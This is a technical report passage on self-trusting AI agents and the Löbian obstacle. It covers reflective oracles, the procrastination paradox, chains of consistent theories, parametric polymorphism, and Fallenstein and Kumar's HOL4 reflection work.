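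The failure is easiest to follow with reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle answers whether a program returns 1 with a probability above some threshold, even when the program itself queries the oracle. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may give either answer. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* defines a program Ai that returns 1 if agent i presses the button, and a program Bi that returns 1 if agent i or a later agent does. Bi queries the oracle about "Ai or Bi+1" because searching through all the agents might take forever. Agent i has to press the button if the probability that Bi+1 returns 1 is below 1, and may do anything if it is exactly 1.

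Suppose some Bi had a probability below 1. Then Bi+1 would too, since Bi returns 1 whenever Bi+1 does. Agent i would therefore have to press, which would give Bi probability 1, a contradiction. So every Bi has probability 1. Nothing else constrains the agents, so the oracle may still give every Ai probability 0. Some agent is then certain to press the button even though each individual agent is certain not to, which is the probabilistic counterpart of ω-inconsistency.

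### Does endless postponement matter in practice?

A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem so unlikely and so many ways of reasoning fail in them. Another commenter located the error in the missing base case, since each agent relies on the next to press the button and the chain never ends. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a counter that falls with each successor, some agent eventually presses the button. With a known deadline, for example, the last agent has to press it because there is no later agent to rely on.

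Fallenstein and Soares reply that the informal reasoning does not depend on how the agent works and "merely requires a sufficient amount of trust" in its successor. The results on probabilistic logic and reflective oracles support this. In addition, a person sees at once that the button has to be pressed now or at some definite time, so a formal agent that misses this lacks something that human reasoning has.

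*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* credits Fallenstein with one possible remedy, which is to make the agent's utility depend less and less on later events, so that sufficiently late actions hardly affect it. This rules out a button that is worth as much after a billion years as it is today. But it also means that, for some finite time t, a good civilisation that lasts until t and then dies is almost as valuable as one that lasts indefinitely, which not everyone will accept.

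The objection is right about goals with a known deadline. "Somebody presses the button before noon tomorrow" is a checkable sentence, and every consistent theory is right about such sentences, so Herreshoff's chain would serve that goal despite its false theorems. Fallenstein and Soares's reply does not show that real systems will have goals without deadlines. But if they do, even a single agent that uses T0 could choose the same futile plan as the successor that used PA + "PA is inconsistent", except that its program would wait for a contradiction in ZF before pressing the button.

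## How much soundness can an endless chain of trusted successors keep?

Every theory in Herreshoff's chain has false theorems because it proves the full soundness schema for the next one. At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Christiano and Fallenstein built a chain of sound theories, in which each theory proves less about the next than in Herreshoff's. They kept the condition ψ(n), now stated for ZFC as "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", but Tn's only axiom besides those of PA is "if ψ(n), then Tn+1 is consistent".

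### A chain of sound theories

If ZFC is consistent, PA proves each ψ(n), so Tn proves that Tn+1 is consistent and therefore Π1-sound.

Fallenstein shows that T0 is consistent by the same argument as for Herreshoff's chain, with consistency statements in place of soundness schemas. The later theories are consistent too. If Tn+1 were inconsistent, Tn would prove both that Tn+1 is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so Tn would also be inconsistent.

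Since Tn+1 is consistent, the extra axiom of Tn is true. The other axioms are those of PA, so Tn is sound. This argument fails for Herreshoff's chain, where the extra axioms falsely state that the next theory is sound. The derivation of "ZF is inconsistent" also fails here. It relied on deriving this sentence in Tn from the fact that Tn+1 proves it, but the consistency of Tn+1 doesn't justify that step, because the sentence is Σ1 and a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences.

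The argument assumes that PA is sound and ZFC is consistent. As before, the soundness of PA is enough if ψ(n) refers to contradictions in T0 instead.

Each successor still loses some theorems. Tn proves everything Tn+1 proves, and also proves that Tn+1 is consistent, which Tn+1 cannot prove. Fallenstein uses the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, to argue that this loss is limited. The ordinals never increase along the chain and cannot decrease forever, so from some point on they are all the same. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA.

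### Which goals need only consistency

For "never destroy the world" and other Π1 goals with checkable actions, consistency is enough, so an agent that uses Tn can approve a successor that uses Tn+1. But an agent that does nothing might achieve such a goal, so it would be useful to cover agents that try to do well. Fallenstein and Soares do this for discounted utility. Let u(t) be the expected utility that the proposed action yields at step t, and v(t) the expected utility of the fallback, both between 0 and 1. The weights γ0, γ1, γ2, ... determine how much each step counts, and their sum is a finite number c. The agent wants to prove that the weighted sum of all the u(t) is at least that of all the v(t). This compares two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to the following inequality for all numbers M and N:

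γ0u(0) + … + γMu(M) + (γM+1 + γM+2 + …) ≥ γ0v(0) + … + γNv(N)

The left side gives the action the maximum utility at every step after M, and the right side gives the fallback zero utility at every step after N. The inequality therefore always holds if the action is at least as good as the fallback. If the action is worse, the inequality fails once M and N are large enough, because both sides approach the true totals. For example, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the steps after the first ten add at most 1/1024 to the total.

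The infinite sum on the left equals c minus the sum of the weights up to γM. If a program can compute the weights, c and the expected utilities as exact fractions, it can check the inequality for any given M and N. The comparison is then Π1, and the chain works for an agent that maximises discounted utility, but not for one that values a button press equally whenever it happens.

### Between 1-consistency and 2-consistency

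Logicians already knew that such chains exist. Haim Gaifman asked whether there is a computable sequence of consistent theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay independently found that there is, and Łełyk and Walsh state the result for sound theories. The companion result, that PA cannot prove "for every n, Tn proves that Tn+1 is consistent", also applies to Christiano and Fallenstein's chain. However, PA proves the statement for each particular n, and a parent about to build one successor needs it for only one n.

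Could each theory prove something stronger about the next? Pakhomov and Walsh, in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018), show that the limit lies between 1-consistency and 2-consistency. Suppose that a program lists a chain in which T0 is 2-consistent and each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. Let D be the sentence "some program lists such a chain". The proof has four steps:

1. Reason in PA + D and choose such a chain. Let F be the sentence that T1, T2, T3, ... all contain PA and that each proves the next 2-consistent. F is true, and it is Π2 because it says that certain proofs exist for every n.
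2. T0 is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. Hence T0 + F is consistent.
3. T0 proves that T1 is 2-consistent. So T0 + F proves that the chain starting at T1 is again of the required kind, and therefore proves D.
4. T0 contains PA, so PA + D is consistent.

PA + D proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes D, and no such chain exists.

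For 1-consistency the proof fails at step 2, because a 1-consistent theory can contradict a true Π2 sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh construct a chain for this case, over elementary arithmetic instead of PA. Its nth theory states that some number p encodes a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in a certain fragment of PA, and that one can add Π2-soundness statements p − n times in succession. The fragment is sound, so no standard number can be p and the theories are unsound, but all their Π2 theorems are true. The chain can be endless because one can subtract 1 from a nonstandard p any standard number of times without reaching 0.

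A construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids the false axioms. Let U be a theory which states that PA is 1-consistent, that PA + "PA is 1-consistent" is 1-consistent, and so on for any number of repetitions. If every Σ1 sentence with a proof in U encoded by a number up to n is true, Tn is PA + "Tn+1 is 1-consistent". Otherwise, Tn is PA. If PA is sound, so is U, and the condition holds for every n. Łełyk and Walsh prove that every Tn is 1-consistent. The extra axioms are therefore true, and the theories are sound by the same argument as for Christiano and Fallenstein's chain.

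Extending the theorem about 2-consistency to ω-consistency is this report's inference. ω-consistency implies 2-consistency, and PA can prove this because the argument uses only elementary facts about proofs. A theory that proves the next one ω-consistent therefore also proves it 2-consistent. So, by the theorem, no program can list a chain of ω-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is ω-consistent. Without that requirement on proofs, the theories in a listed chain can all be ω-consistent, since sound theories always are.

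### Does this help with requests and buttons?

1-consistency is enough for Π2 goals such as "every request is answered later", so Łełyk and Walsh's construction seems to provide an endless chain of agents for such goals. But an agent must also find the proofs. In Christiano and Fallenstein's chain, it only has to check that the number n does not encode a contradiction. In Łełyk and Walsh's, it has to confirm every Σ1 sentence that U proves by a proof encoded by a number up to n. Some of these sentences are claims that a program halts, and U has short proofs of this for programs that would run longer than any physical computer could last. Confirming them in PA may take much longer proofs than in U. So the existence of the chain does not mean that a real agent could get far along it.

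The theorem also doesn't settle how an agent should treat the button that somebody has to press at some time. Suppose each agent searches for a proof that a later agent will press the button, gives up after a fixed time, and presses the button if it has found none. If the first agent waits, it has found such a proof in T0. Since T0 is sound, somebody does press the button. But this happens only because some agent fails to find a proof in time, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the others wait before that. If the agents search without a time limit, "some later agent presses the button" is Σ2, and 1-consistency is no longer enough for one agent to rely on the next agent's proof.

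### Chains that no program can list

The logicians Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether 2-consistent theories could form such a chain if no program could list it. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula of arithmetic describes the chain. If a program lists the chain, PA can prove which theory Tn+1 is by working through the program's steps. With a more complicated description, Tn may be unable to prove which theory comes next, but it could still prove that whatever theory fits the description is 2-consistent.

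| The formula describes | Tn proves 2-consistency of | Chains exist for some | No chain exists for any |
|---|---|---|---|
| the axioms of each theory | whatever axioms fit the description of Tn+1 | Π1 formula | Σ1 formula |
| a program that lists each theory's axioms | whatever program fits the description of Tn+1 | Π2 formula | Σ2 formula |
| a program that lists each theory's axioms | the actual program for Tn+1 | – | Σ2 formula, if each Tn proves that there is a next program |

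The bottom row comes closest to the situation of a parent, which has to write an actual program for its successor. One of Łełyk and Walsh's chains for the top row shows the difficulty. It replaces 1-consistency with 2-consistency, and Σ1 sentences with Σ2 sentences, in the chain from the 1-consistency case. The proviso always holds, so a program could write down the correct axioms of every theory. But the proviso now concerns Σ2 sentences, which PA cannot always confirm. By Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, infinitely many of the theories cannot prove which axioms the next theory has. A parent that used one of them would trust the next theory under its description, but could not prove that the program it was writing used that theory.

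For theories that also describe sets of numbers, Pakhomov and Walsh prove a stronger limit. A chain of these theories, however complicated, cannot be endless if every theory in it is right about all sentences of the form "for every set X of numbers, ...", where the rest of the sentence quantifies only over numbers, and proves that the next theory is right about them too.

### One theory with an unknown number

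Fallenstein also proposed parametric polymorphism, in which the parent and its successor use the same theory. This theory, PAκ, adds to PA a name κ for an unspecified number and, for every formula φ, the axiom "if κ > 0 and PAκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". The diagonal lemma allows PAκ to refer to itself.

An induction shows that the axioms are true whatever number κ names:

1. If κ names 0, the extra axioms hold because their condition "κ > 0" is false.
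2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ names n. Then all the theorems are true as well, so if PAκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. This is what the extra axioms say when κ names n + 1, so they are true in that case too.

PAκ proves "if κ > 0, then PAκ is consistent". It does not prove κ > 0, because its theorems also hold when κ names 0. It therefore cannot use this result to prove its own consistency, which would violate Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

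A parent agent that acts only after proving in PAκ that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps can approve a successor with the same rule and the same theory. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor acts only if PAκ proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps, and the extra axioms then imply that the action keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps. The parent has to prove directly that its own step is safe, which makes κ steps in all. The designers, unlike the agent, can conclude that the world stays safe for any number of steps, because the theorem is true whatever number κ names.

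The drawbacks are that the goal has to mention κ and that the agent cannot prove κ is at least 1. It therefore cannot use its trust in its successor to prove that the world will still be safe a year from now. It also has difficulty delegating tasks. To prove that someone will press the button, it needs an argument that works even if κ is 0, and in that case the extra axioms give it no reason to believe its successor's theorems. This blocks the reasoning behind endless postponement, but it also prevents the agent from leaving the button to a successor that would need new proofs to work out how to reach it.

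### An implementation in a proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implement a version of this idea in HOL4, a program that checks formal proofs. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes HOL (higher-order logic) as a popular family of such proof assistants. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the mechanism that approves replacements.

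The HOL construction replaces κ with a number t of nested large cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the sets below each one form a model of set theory. With one such cardinal, HOL can construct a model of its own logic and conclude that whatever the logic proves is true. A proof inside the model cannot use the same cardinal again, so trusting proofs that assume t cardinals requires t + 1. The operating system accepts an update only with a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested cardinals implies that the new version stays safe for t further updates. Trusting this proof uses up one cardinal, but installing the update leaves one fewer update to cover, so the same requirement works for every later version.

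The result assumes that for every t there are t nested cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar derive this from a still stronger axiom that set theorists often study, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal. The arithmetical version needs only the soundness of PA.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external reviewer praised Fallenstein and Kumar's work as the first system to support arbitrarily deep reasoning of this kind in a general-purpose proof assistant. But the reviewer noted that they had not tried it on a self-updating program and did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. Two internal reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would face the problem, and one of them suggested that a finite ladder of theories would be an easier solution.

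In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with the external reviewer's overview and reported that Kumar's follow-up project was progressing slowly because HOL itself needed more development. Soares wrote that the aim was to encourage better tools for verifying adaptive systems, not to build AI out of theorem provers. Soares also replied that the finite ladder helps in a sense but does not explain how a reasoner can trust its own reasoning.
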